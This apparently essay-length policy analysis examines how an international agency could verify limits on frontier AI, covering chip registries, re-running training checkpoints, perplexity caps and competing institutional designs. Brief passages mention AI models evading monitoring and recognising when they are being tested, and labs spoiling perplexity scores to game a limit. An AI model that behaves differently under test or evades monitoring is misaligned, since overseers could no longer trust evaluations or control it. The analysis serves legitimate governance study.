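A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip and where it is. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include one. Nobody runs a complete registry, but the research group Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It located the buildings for only 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

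A million chips as fast as those in the example could carry out about 30 such training runs at once. The IAEA, by comparison, worries about losing track of enough plutonium for one bomb. An official registry would track chips better than Epoch AI does, because manufacturers could report each new chip as it left the factory, but someone would still have to find the chips they had already sold.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs: watching the chips already under control, keeping new chips from slipping away, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as training becomes cheaper. Even now, they could not rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips that a government had concealed. An agency that can't find such sites "monitors only the compute that actors choose to show". Inspectors missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991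 in the same way. But the paper's 10,000-chip threshold for satellite detection rests on a single study that used public sources, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Physical inspection is the most mature method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to verify compliance with rules on AI hardware, rates it as deployable now. Inspectors can confirm that the declared chips are present, look for undeclared ones and check the wiring between them. They can't tell what a rack is computing by looking at it.

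The number of large sites is manageable. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of data centres above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325, and the IAEA already covers more than 1,300 nuclear sites. The estimate was probably too low even then, and companies have built many more since. If the agency had to cover every site above 0.1 MW, it would have 10,000 to 30,000 to inspect. The agency would also have to visit often, because a lab with 100,000 chips could finish the run in the example in 29 days.

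Between visits, the agency could rely on checks built into the chips. A chip might report its location, record how much computing it has done, or run only with a current licence. These checks would serve roughly the same purpose as the IAEA's seals and cameras. Researchers have proposed several designs, but Koopmanschap and Barten consider the details unfinished, and older chips lack the necessary security features. Inspectors could instead attach their own sensors to the power supply and network cables. Whether these would work for every kind of chip is an open question.

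Inspectors could check what a lab did with its chips by re-running parts of its training. During a declared run, the lab would save the model's weights at regular intervals, along with a record of the data and code it used. Inspectors would later pick some intervals at random, start from the saved weights, repeat the training on a machine they trust and compare the result with the next saved version. If the two didn't match, the lab's record would be wrong.

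Random sampling keeps the compute needed for this fairly low. If a lab had falsified 2% of the intervals, inspectors who checked 150 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, since 0.98¹⁵⁰ is about 0.05. If the lab had saved 10,000 intervals, those checks would take 1.5% of the original compute, or about 480 chips for 90 days in the example. Inspectors would have to tolerate small mismatches, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware.

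A major limitation of re-running is that it can only show whether a declared run happened as the lab described. An undeclared run has no record to check. Only three of the eight proposals include re-running, while seven include on-site inspectors. Re-running is also best suited to pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers and actions, the model generates much of its own training data, which inspectors would also have to reproduce.

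An agency could close part of the gap by accounting for all of a lab's compute, much as the IAEA accounts for a plant's plutonium. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed that each company log who used every chip-hour and for what. The company would then sort the work into categories, such as serving customers and improving capabilities, and perhaps publish the totals every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. A pause or slowdown could then cap the share of compute used to improve capabilities, which falls from about two-thirds to a fifth in their example.

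Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a lab's compute, a lab with a million chips could have 60,000 in dispute, enough for nearly two of the runs in the example at once. A year later, with sixfold better algorithms, the same number of chips would be enough for eleven. The IAEA has a similar problem at large reprocessing plants, but the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't fall every year as the compute needed for a run does.

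Algorithms may be the harder problem, and an agency could limit them only by monitoring research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could do this under an agreement to hold back superintelligence. It points out that researchers need compute to test their ideas and that few people can currently advance the frontier, both of which would help an inspector. It also predicts that AI will take over much of the research, which would leave fewer people to interview but might leave more complete computer records.

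These methods also have to work quickly enough for other governments to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a pause between rival countries during which the supply of compute keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier, so the others have less time to notice and react. In the model, an agreement can hold only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country no more than it gains from cooperating. This is discouraging because AI agreements would probably start with weak monitoring and improve it later, as nuclear agreements did.

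### Measuring the model instead

If compute is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do, an agency might measure the model directly, for example by its perplexity, which measures how well it predicts text it hasn't seen before. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models this way.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity depends on the probabilities, p, that it gave to the n tokens that actually came next:

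perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

Suppose the text is "The cat sat", with one token per word, and the model gave these tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the reciprocal, 4, so on average the model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of the perplexity, here about 1.39, which they call log-perplexity or loss.

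Pachocki argued that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that surprising new abilities have mainly appeared as models got better at it. Perplexity would track that improvement regardless of how much of the research AI was doing. Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" in their November post. It would also suit inspectors, because anyone with access to the model and a test text can recompute the score without reconstructing how the lab trained the model.

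OpenAI published its own scores, which labs rarely do. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but didn't know what they would be. He proposed that labs agree not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

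Such a limit might bind very soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the scores for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one.

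Past scores suggest that a limit on perplexity often wouldn't stop the dangerous models, because perplexity measures only pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) compares several models' losses with an overall index of their capabilities. GPT-4o and o3, a later model that reasons before it answers, had almost the same loss, about 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on the index. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A loss limit of 0.90 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

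Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also credits it for much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Models improved enormously in that time, but an inspector who tracked only perplexity would have reported very little progress.

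Kaplan listed three drawbacks of a limit on loss, according to oaoage's summary. First, loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning. Second, labs can change a model's loss by changing how they train or test it. Third, a limit would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make a model stronger. Lorica adds that while labs wait for the limit to rise, they could develop better training methods to use as soon as it does.

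Comparing labs is difficult too, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose another lab's model gives "The cat sat" the same overall probability, 1/64, but splits the phrase into six tokens. The sixth root of 1/64 is 1/2, so its perplexity is 2, which is half as high even though the prediction is equally good. Davidmanheim (2026) noted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which would make Anthropic's models look closer to a shared limit than they were.

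Labs can easily fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens, and several OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for the difference wasn't hard. The choice of text is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI measured its models on private code from its own codebase, and Anthropic used its own data in its own units. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan therefore thought people could compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. An agency would need its own test text and would have to keep it secret, because a model trained on it would score too well.

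The agency would also have to account for labs that deliberately worsened their models' perplexity scores. In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could surely raise a model's perplexity while barely hurting the abilities the developer cared about. Davidmanheim thought perplexity was harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agreed that a lab could easily spoil the score on a known text if it tried.

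Even an honest and comparable perplexity score may not indicate how dangerous a model is. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. The recent break in OpenAI's perplexity trend doesn't show up in broader capability indices. METR has suggested that this mismatch may arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR described the note proposing this hypothesis as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual research.

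Kaplan preferred a combination of measures, covering a model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear but harder to measure, because the inspector has to test the model's behaviour, which, unlike the weight of plutonium, could change during an inspection. Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising when somebody is testing them.

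Perplexity is probably still worth collecting. A sudden drop would give inspectors a reason to look more closely, as a discrepancy in the nuclear material accounts does at a nuclear plant. Perplexity would work poorly as the only limit, and Pachocki did not propose using it that way.

### What outsiders could see in 2026

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a lab with access to its systems and staff. The evaluator can find out things that no sensor can detect, such as whether a team ignored a warning or whether AI designed an experiment by itself. METR put this method into practice in 2026, when it used unpublished company information to examine how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic.

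Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could disclose the removals and say whether a finding depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could accelerate other developers. METR also published a table showing which kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

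This is much better than a company assessing itself, and because METR is allowed to point out the gaps, it is hard to mislead readers quietly. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the main points. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. A second expert ought to see evidence like that. An international agency's board would have trouble deciding whether a lab had broken the rules if it saw only a table of redactions.

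OpenAI made a generous disclosure by showing outsiders the perplexity of 13 models. METR's analysts could fit a trend to those figures, but they could not re-run the test from what OpenAI had published, because the text came from the company's private code. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI admitted it had little test data, and that the researcher Toby Ord suspected the measurement had produced the shape of the curve.

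In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic said it would go further by embedding evaluators from several organisations and giving them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as how much of Anthropic's research is done by AI. As described, this access is deeper than an IAEA inspector gets on a routine visit, but it would depend on Anthropic's invitation, whereas IAEA inspectors have a legal right to enter.

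Auditors can't yet offer the strongest form of assurance at any lab. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a four-level scale of assurance by Miles Brundage and colleagues. At the highest level, auditors would detect a company that was actively deceiving them. This would require short-notice inspections, destructive tests on samples of hardware, and continuous monitoring. Brundage and colleagues consider this level not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

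Whistleblowers can help where inspectors have no access, and five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would protect them. An employee might reveal an undeclared data centre or a false log that other methods had missed. A legal channel for such reports needs no new technology, so a government could set one up immediately. But the agency can't control when tips arrive, and it would have to confirm them by other means. A small secret site also has fewer employees who might speak up, and under some governments they would risk far more than their jobs.

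### Can inspectors check a secret without learning it?

Labs want to hide nearly everything an inspector would want to see. Copying the weights gives someone the model, and learning the training methods may let them build a similar one for much less money. If inspectors came from rival countries, as they do at the IAEA, companies and governments would fear, sometimes correctly, that inspections were being used for espionage.

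Letting inspectors test the data without taking it away would partly solve this. They could run their tests on a machine inside the lab that has no outside connection, and leave with only the results. The lab could keep the machine afterwards, so that nothing else stored on it left the building. Inspectors would need to examine the machine beforehand to make sure it wasn't rigged to give false results, and the lab would need to check that it had no hidden transmitter.

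Cryptography can help inspectors check the records. When a lab saves a file of model weights, it can compute a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and give it to the agency the same day. Nobody can work out the weights from the hash, but changing even one weight would produce a different hash. When inspectors later choose an interval to re-run, they can use the hash to confirm that the lab is showing them the weights it originally saved, not a version made up for the inspection. They still need the re-run because the hash doesn't prove that the original record was genuine.

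More ambitious "proof of training" methods would let a lab show that it had followed a declared procedure without exposing the model. Koopmanschap and Barten list these methods, along with licences enforced by the chips, among the ways to make inspection less intrusive, but leave the implementation and costs to future work. Their cruder fallback, if these methods prove too slow or too expensive for frontier models, is to switch off hardware that the agency can't verify and keep checking that it stays off. That would protect the lab's secrets, but a company would be unlikely to agree to it for long.

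Some secrets are harder to protect because the agency needs to understand them. To enforce a cap on capabilities research, it has to decide which experiments count, and it can't tell an experiment's purpose from a hash. Dean and Larsen suggested publishing descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that a company had classified as something other than capabilities research. The agency also has to know roughly how efficient the best labs' methods have become to keep a compute threshold up to date, and that is some of the labs' most commercially valuable information.

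Companies sometimes disclose such information voluntarily. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's scores showed competitors more clearly where the company stood, but that the urgent need for shared safety measures justified it. McCandlish gave a similar reason twelve days later for revealing how little compute Anthropic had used. An agency could reasonably ask for figures like these first, since they are useful to an inspector and much less useful to a thief than the model weights. These disclosures are weak evidence of what a military laboratory would be willing to show.

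## Which other institutions have been proposed for the same task?

Institutions other than an IAEA-like agency could count chips or send evaluators into a lab. The main alternatives are an industry standards body, a joint laboratory, a scheme that certifies countries, a network of government institutes, and an agreement to slow or halt the race to superintelligence. They differ in who belongs and in how they divide the work of setting standards, inspecting, judging compliance and responding to a breach.

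### An industry body like FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by their fees. It writes rules, examines firms, and can fine or expel them. Expulsion is a serious threat because US law requires nearly every firm that trades shares for the public to belong. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and hears appeals.

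Demis Hassabis proposed a similar body on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The United States would set it up, and the industry would pay for most of it so that it could afford first-rate experts and enough compute for large-scale testing. Any lab whose model scored above certain thresholds on the body's benchmarks would count as a frontier lab. At first, labs would volunteer their models up to 30 days before release, and testers would look for risks such as hacking ability, biological dangers and signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough.

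The main attraction of Hassabis's proposed body is speed. The IAEA took six years after the Gulf War to adopt the Additional Protocol, whereas Hassabis wanted the tests updated about every three months. He told Axios that the body could ideally be running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). A known procedure would also suit the labs. In June, an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called Hassabis's framework "excellent" (Axios, *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, 2026).

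Three days after Hassabis published, Bloomberg reported that White House officials were reviewing a version of the idea based on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decided to go ahead without the government. They hoped to launch their body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that it would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents and certify outside auditors, but that its enforcement powers were still undefined.

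A standards body set up without the government would lack most of what makes FINRA effective. A broker that FINRA expels can't do business with the public, but a lab that left a voluntary body could keep training models. Some companies may never join. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

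Companies outside the founding group also fear that their larger competitors will write rules to suit themselves. The Straits Times reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Hassabis's original design addresses this fear reasonably well. It exempts everyone below the frontier, and he told Axios that independent members would hold a majority on the board. The three companies would need to keep both features in their own version.

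### Should the industry body do its own testing?

The three founders also disagreed about whether their body should test models itself or leave that to independent evaluators, according to 虎嗅网. A single tester could give every lab the same tests and keep them secret. Hassabis wanted the body to write its own tests eventually, so that labs couldn't train their models to pass them. But an organisation that the labs founded and paid for would then write the rules, run the tests and grade its founders' models.

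Outside evaluators are more independent in principle, but they need money, computing power and access to unreleased models, and the labs control that access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they worried about trade secrets. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some evaluators had also drawn political criticism for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and includes many people who fear that AI will cause human extinction.

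The body could avoid some of these problems by collecting a fee from every lab and assigning the evaluators itself, so that no lab chose or paid its own evaluator. Under the current plan, which the White House announced in early December, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would each hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the pledges were voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

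Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a government agency like the US Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. According to 虎嗅网, Anthropic's draft legislation would let the US Commerce Department intervene in a model's training or use if the model might cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure 50 people. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* found that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all wanted outside tests before release and a single standards body, but disagreed about how much power Washington should have.

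Even with legal backing, an American body would have limited reach. Hassabis wanted it to cover frontier models from every country, whether or not their developers publish the weights. Most commercial developers want American customers, so exclusion from the market would be a real penalty. It would matter much less to a foreign military laboratory or to a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) described growing support for the idea in July, in a newsletter that also covered Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese lab Moonshot that had shocked the industry.

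### A joint laboratory like CERN

Twelve European states founded CERN because particle accelerators were becoming too expensive for any one of them. They shared the costs and gave each member one vote on the governing council. CERN's founding convention bars work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. CERN has no authority over physicists elsewhere, and American and Soviet laboratories kept building their own accelerators.

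By early 2025 Hassabis was describing his long-standing idea of a CERN for AI as an international research collaboration on the last steps towards AGI. He wanted to pair it with a body like the IAEA, to watch for unsafe projects elsewhere, and with something like the United Nations, so that many countries could help decide how to use the technology. His July 2026 proposal for an American standards body included neither the research collaboration nor the IAEA-like body, though he hoped it would be the start of international standards.

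Altman's "Demis plan" is more drastic than CERN. European governments added CERN to the existing laboratories, but Altman's plan would absorb the leading AI labs or their frontier work. The combined lab would presumably have to guard its model weights closely, whereas CERN publishes its results. The plan would also have to combine companies that have shareholders, customers and government contracts, which 虎嗅网 pointed out is much harder than getting several universities to cooperate.

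A merger of the labs would deal with the race between them directly, whereas an IAEA-like agency would leave them in competition and try to catch the ones that took dangerous shortcuts. In a merged lab, the safety team could delay a model for three months without losing the lead to a competitor. Researchers could also pool their chips and safety work, and any outside inspector would have only one organisation to watch.

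But a joint laboratory has none of the four powers over anyone who stays outside it. It would also set its own rules and check its own work. If its researchers made a serious mistake, there might be no equally capable developer elsewhere to notice. 虎嗅网 asked whether OpenAI would accept a merged lab run by Google, or Google one run by OpenAI, and suspected that the struggle for power would continue inside the institution.

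Governments could reduce the danger by dividing control, for example by requiring several states to approve each larger training run. That would improve on today, when a company can largely make this decision by itself. But CERN's founders were mostly friendly states sharing research with little direct military value, and it's hard to imagine the United States and China sharing superintelligence on the same terms. If one of them stayed out, the members would have to either accept a competitor or find a way to stop it, which would still require inspectors.

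### Certifying countries

The Centre for the Governance of AI's 2023 proposal, by Robert Trager and colleagues, would certify countries and leave each government to regulate its own companies. Aviation already works roughly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets minimum standards and audits countries' regulators, but its members decide whose aircraft to let in.

In May 2021 the United States judged that Mexico's aviation regulator fell below the international standard. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until September 2023, when Mexico regained its rating. An airline with an excellent safety record lost business because its government's oversight was poor, so it had a strong reason to demand better.

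Trager and colleagues wanted import bans to create the same pressure in AI. Members could also refuse to sell chips to an uncertified country. The organisation would set standards and then inspect and judge regulators, while members would impose penalties through their own trade laws, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Foreign inspectors would spend more time with regulators than inside labs, so companies would have less reason to fear espionage.

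A trade ban works best when the country it targets depends on the trade more than the country imposing it does. Mexico's airlines depend heavily on American passengers, but a small country that refused to import American AI would mostly hurt itself. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether AI had helped to design a car. And a government could keep its most dangerous model at home, where a trade ban would not affect it.

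Withholding chips is the best answer to these problems, because even the United States depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands for them. Those countries could in theory withhold supplies from an uncertified superpower, but they rely on the United States for their defence, so they probably would not try. Certification therefore seems better suited to spreading rules from the leading AI countries to everyone else than to restraining the leaders.

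### A network of AI safety institutes

In 2024, Altman suggested linking national AI safety institutes, and OpenAI's September 2026 plan relied on those institutes. Institutes from nine countries and the European Union, but not China, first met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024. They have since run joint tests to find out why different teams get different results from the same model.

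Most institutes have very little legal power. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models for three years, but in October 2026 it wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. A month later, British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed gaps in regulation in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including the lack of any legal right of access to models and of any power to stop dangerous work. American testing also depends on the labs' consent. The Next Web reported that five labs were giving the Commerce Department early access to their models, through an office with fewer than 200 staff and no statutory authority.

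The EU has gone much further. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The EU's AI Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover. The EU therefore has all four powers within one large market, which is more than the IAEA has over nuclear reactor safety. Martino Lena argues that the office still depends partly on the companies, because they decide what counts as "safe" and when they have tested enough. She wants a public classification of these decisions, so that outsiders can at least see which ones a company has made.

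A network of national institutes has a big advantage because its staff already know how to test frontier models. Each country can also strengthen its own law without waiting for a treaty. If the United States and Britain gave their institutes powers like the EU's, the network could cover most of the labs outside China, and shared tests would mean companies didn't have to meet a dozen regulators' different requirements.

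Relying on national institutes would be much less useful between rivals. When an American institute reports that an American lab is following the rules, the Chinese government has little reason to believe it, and the same is true in reverse. Countries accept IAEA inspections partly because the inspectors don't work for the government whose plant they check. Institutes could copy this by sending mixed teams to each other's labs, but they would need new legal rights, and China would have to join.

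### Stopping before superintelligence

An agency of the kind Altman reportedly prefers would let labs continue as long as they followed the rules. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that no rules could currently make this safe, because nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to give a superintelligent AI the right goals. Without that knowledge, nobody can write a safety standard for inspectors to check labs against. The paper's draft agreement would therefore prohibit superintelligence until the problem is solved, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

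The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its governing council. The draft sets two limits on training:

- **Above 10²⁴ operations,** nobody may train a model.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations,** a developer needs the coalition's approval and must accept monitoring.

Smaller runs would need no permission, and people could keep using existing models. The upper limit is a hundredth of the 10²⁶ operations that many regulatory proposals use as a threshold. A lab could reach it in 90 days with about 320 chips like those in the earlier training example, using less than half a megawatt of power, far too little for a satellite to detect.

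Scher and colleagues therefore want to control the chips themselves. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. On the same assumptions, 16 of these chips would take 18 days to reach the lower limit, above which training must be monitored, and almost five years to reach the upper limit, above which it is banned.

Better algorithms would undermine this. If they improved sixfold a year, then after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes about 2 × 10²⁶ today. So the draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. This is probably its most intrusive feature, since governments would police research as well as hardware. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement has serious drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, some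 risk of helping authoritarian governments, and the end of America's lead. They reply that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. This argument is strong for anyone who shares their estimate of the danger and doubts that milder measures would reduce it enough.

They also argue that a narrower pause would soon fail. If only the United States stopped, the closest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, somebody else might catch up within a couple of years. The coalition would attract other countries with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and could impose economic sanctions on those that refused to join.

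### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a less restrictive alternative in July 2026. *AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, so that superintelligence arrives around 2040 instead of within a few years. AI would keep improving under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause development when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those AIs to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

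According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, Plan A would have each country regulate its own companies while the others verified what those companies were doing. The plan explicitly avoids a global regulator. Labs would have to publish almost everything about how they train their models, but customers' conversations would stay private. Both governments would send chips only to licensed data centres that the other side could inspect. Kokotajlo's team thinks the first monitoring equipment would cost several billion dollars and add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

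The most original part is the response to a breach. The world will have far more chips in ten years, so if the deal collapsed then, the race would restart at a much higher speed. To prevent this, each country would give its rival a way to destroy any data centre built after the deal. The rival might hold a kill switch, or the data centres might be in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without bloodshed. Neither country would have to wait for the Security Council before responding. But by then both economies would depend on these data centres, so a false alarm could be catastrophic, and each government would have to trust its rival not to use the switch for blackmail.

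The planners expect some cheating. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the project, reports an estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips would be about 300,000, enough for nine simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. Secret projects could also read the research that everyone else had to publish, but the legal projects would have the same research and about 65 times as many chips. The team calculated that a secret project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

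Plan A may have an advantage over a complete halt here. Under a halt, a cheat can get ahead just by continuing its work, but under Plan A it has to progress faster than legal projects that are also improving. Plan A's supporters also worry about how long any agreement would last. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran less than three years after it was agreed. Scher and colleagues could reply that a rising ceiling only works if somebody can tell how high is safe, and that one mistake might be permanent. Kokotajlo himself puts the chance of catastrophe at about 15% even if governments follow his plan, and his team gives only a 5–20% chance that anything like it will happen.

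### Which designs could lead to an agency?

The table shows who would exercise each power. Its entries for the industry body follow Hassabis's proposal because the companies had not decided what powers their own version would have.

| | Members | Who sets the rules? | Who inspects? | Who judges? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FINRA-style body** | Frontier labs | The body | The body, with help from agencies and auditors | The body | Eventually, exclusion from the US market |
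| **Joint laboratory** | Participating states or labs | The laboratory | The laboratory | The laboratory | Nothing for outsiders |
| **Country certification** | States | The certifying organisation | The organisation inspects regulators, who inspect labs | The organisation | Members restrict trade |
| **Network of institutes** | National institutes | Each government, using shared standards | Each institute, at home | Each government | Depends on national law |
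| **Draft halt agreement** | A coalition led by the US and China | The coalition | The coalition and national intelligence agencies | Coalition members | Sanctions and other pressure |
| **Plan A** | The US and China, then others | The US and China jointly | Each country inspects the others | Each country | Rivals destroy new data centres |

The network is probably the easiest starting point for an agency, because it is already developing common tests and training people to use them. An AI agency could check the work of national institutes, much as the IAEA checks governments' accounts of their nuclear material. It could also check the work of an industry body like Hassabis's, although the labs might later argue that their own body makes an international one unnecessary.

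Certification could grow into an agency if its inspectors gained the right to visit some labs themselves to check what the regulators had told them. Plan A could too, although it rejects a single regulator. Argentina and Brazil agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear facilities through a joint agency, and within months signed an agreement that brought in the IAEA as well. The United States and China might likewise begin by inspecting each other and add neutral inspectors later, when other countries wanted the same assurance.

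A joint laboratory is compatible with an agency if it remains one lab among several, as in Hassabis's original idea. If all the leading labs merged, the agency would instead have to watch one enormous developer and look for secret competitors. The draft halt agreement conflicts with Altman's proposal more directly, because an agency can't approve a lab's work on superintelligence while enforcing a ban on it. But both plans would need many of the same inspectors and chip records. An agency that tracked chips from the beginning could later enforce a halt if governments decided they needed one, but one that only tested finished models would have to start almost from nothing.

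## Would governments create the agency and let it enforce its rules?

The United States, which has the most frontier labs, has already refused. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the country rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). That was about three weeks before Altman reportedly told his staff that he preferred an international agency. China sounds much more willing, and several countries without leading labs are keen. But without American labs, the agency couldn't inspect most of what it needs to.

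### What the United States has refused and accepted

Trump told the General Assembly that he would not stifle something he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution. 정 (2026) reported in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* that the Justice Department would keep watch on AI and that Trump planned to deal with any harm through the existing legal system. He also dismissed safety advocates' warnings by comparing them to warnings about climate change (The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* (2026)). He intended to keep the US ahead in the AI race, saying, "We're leading now over China by a lot" (ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026)).

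Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, repeated the refusal the next day at the Security Council meeting where Altman spoke. He said that worries about controlling AI did not justify a "new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He wanted each government to build its own expertise, with international cooperation limited mainly to sharing good practice. A year earlier, he had told the Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Klare, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, 2025). The refusal is therefore settled policy, which Trump's speech stated most forcefully.

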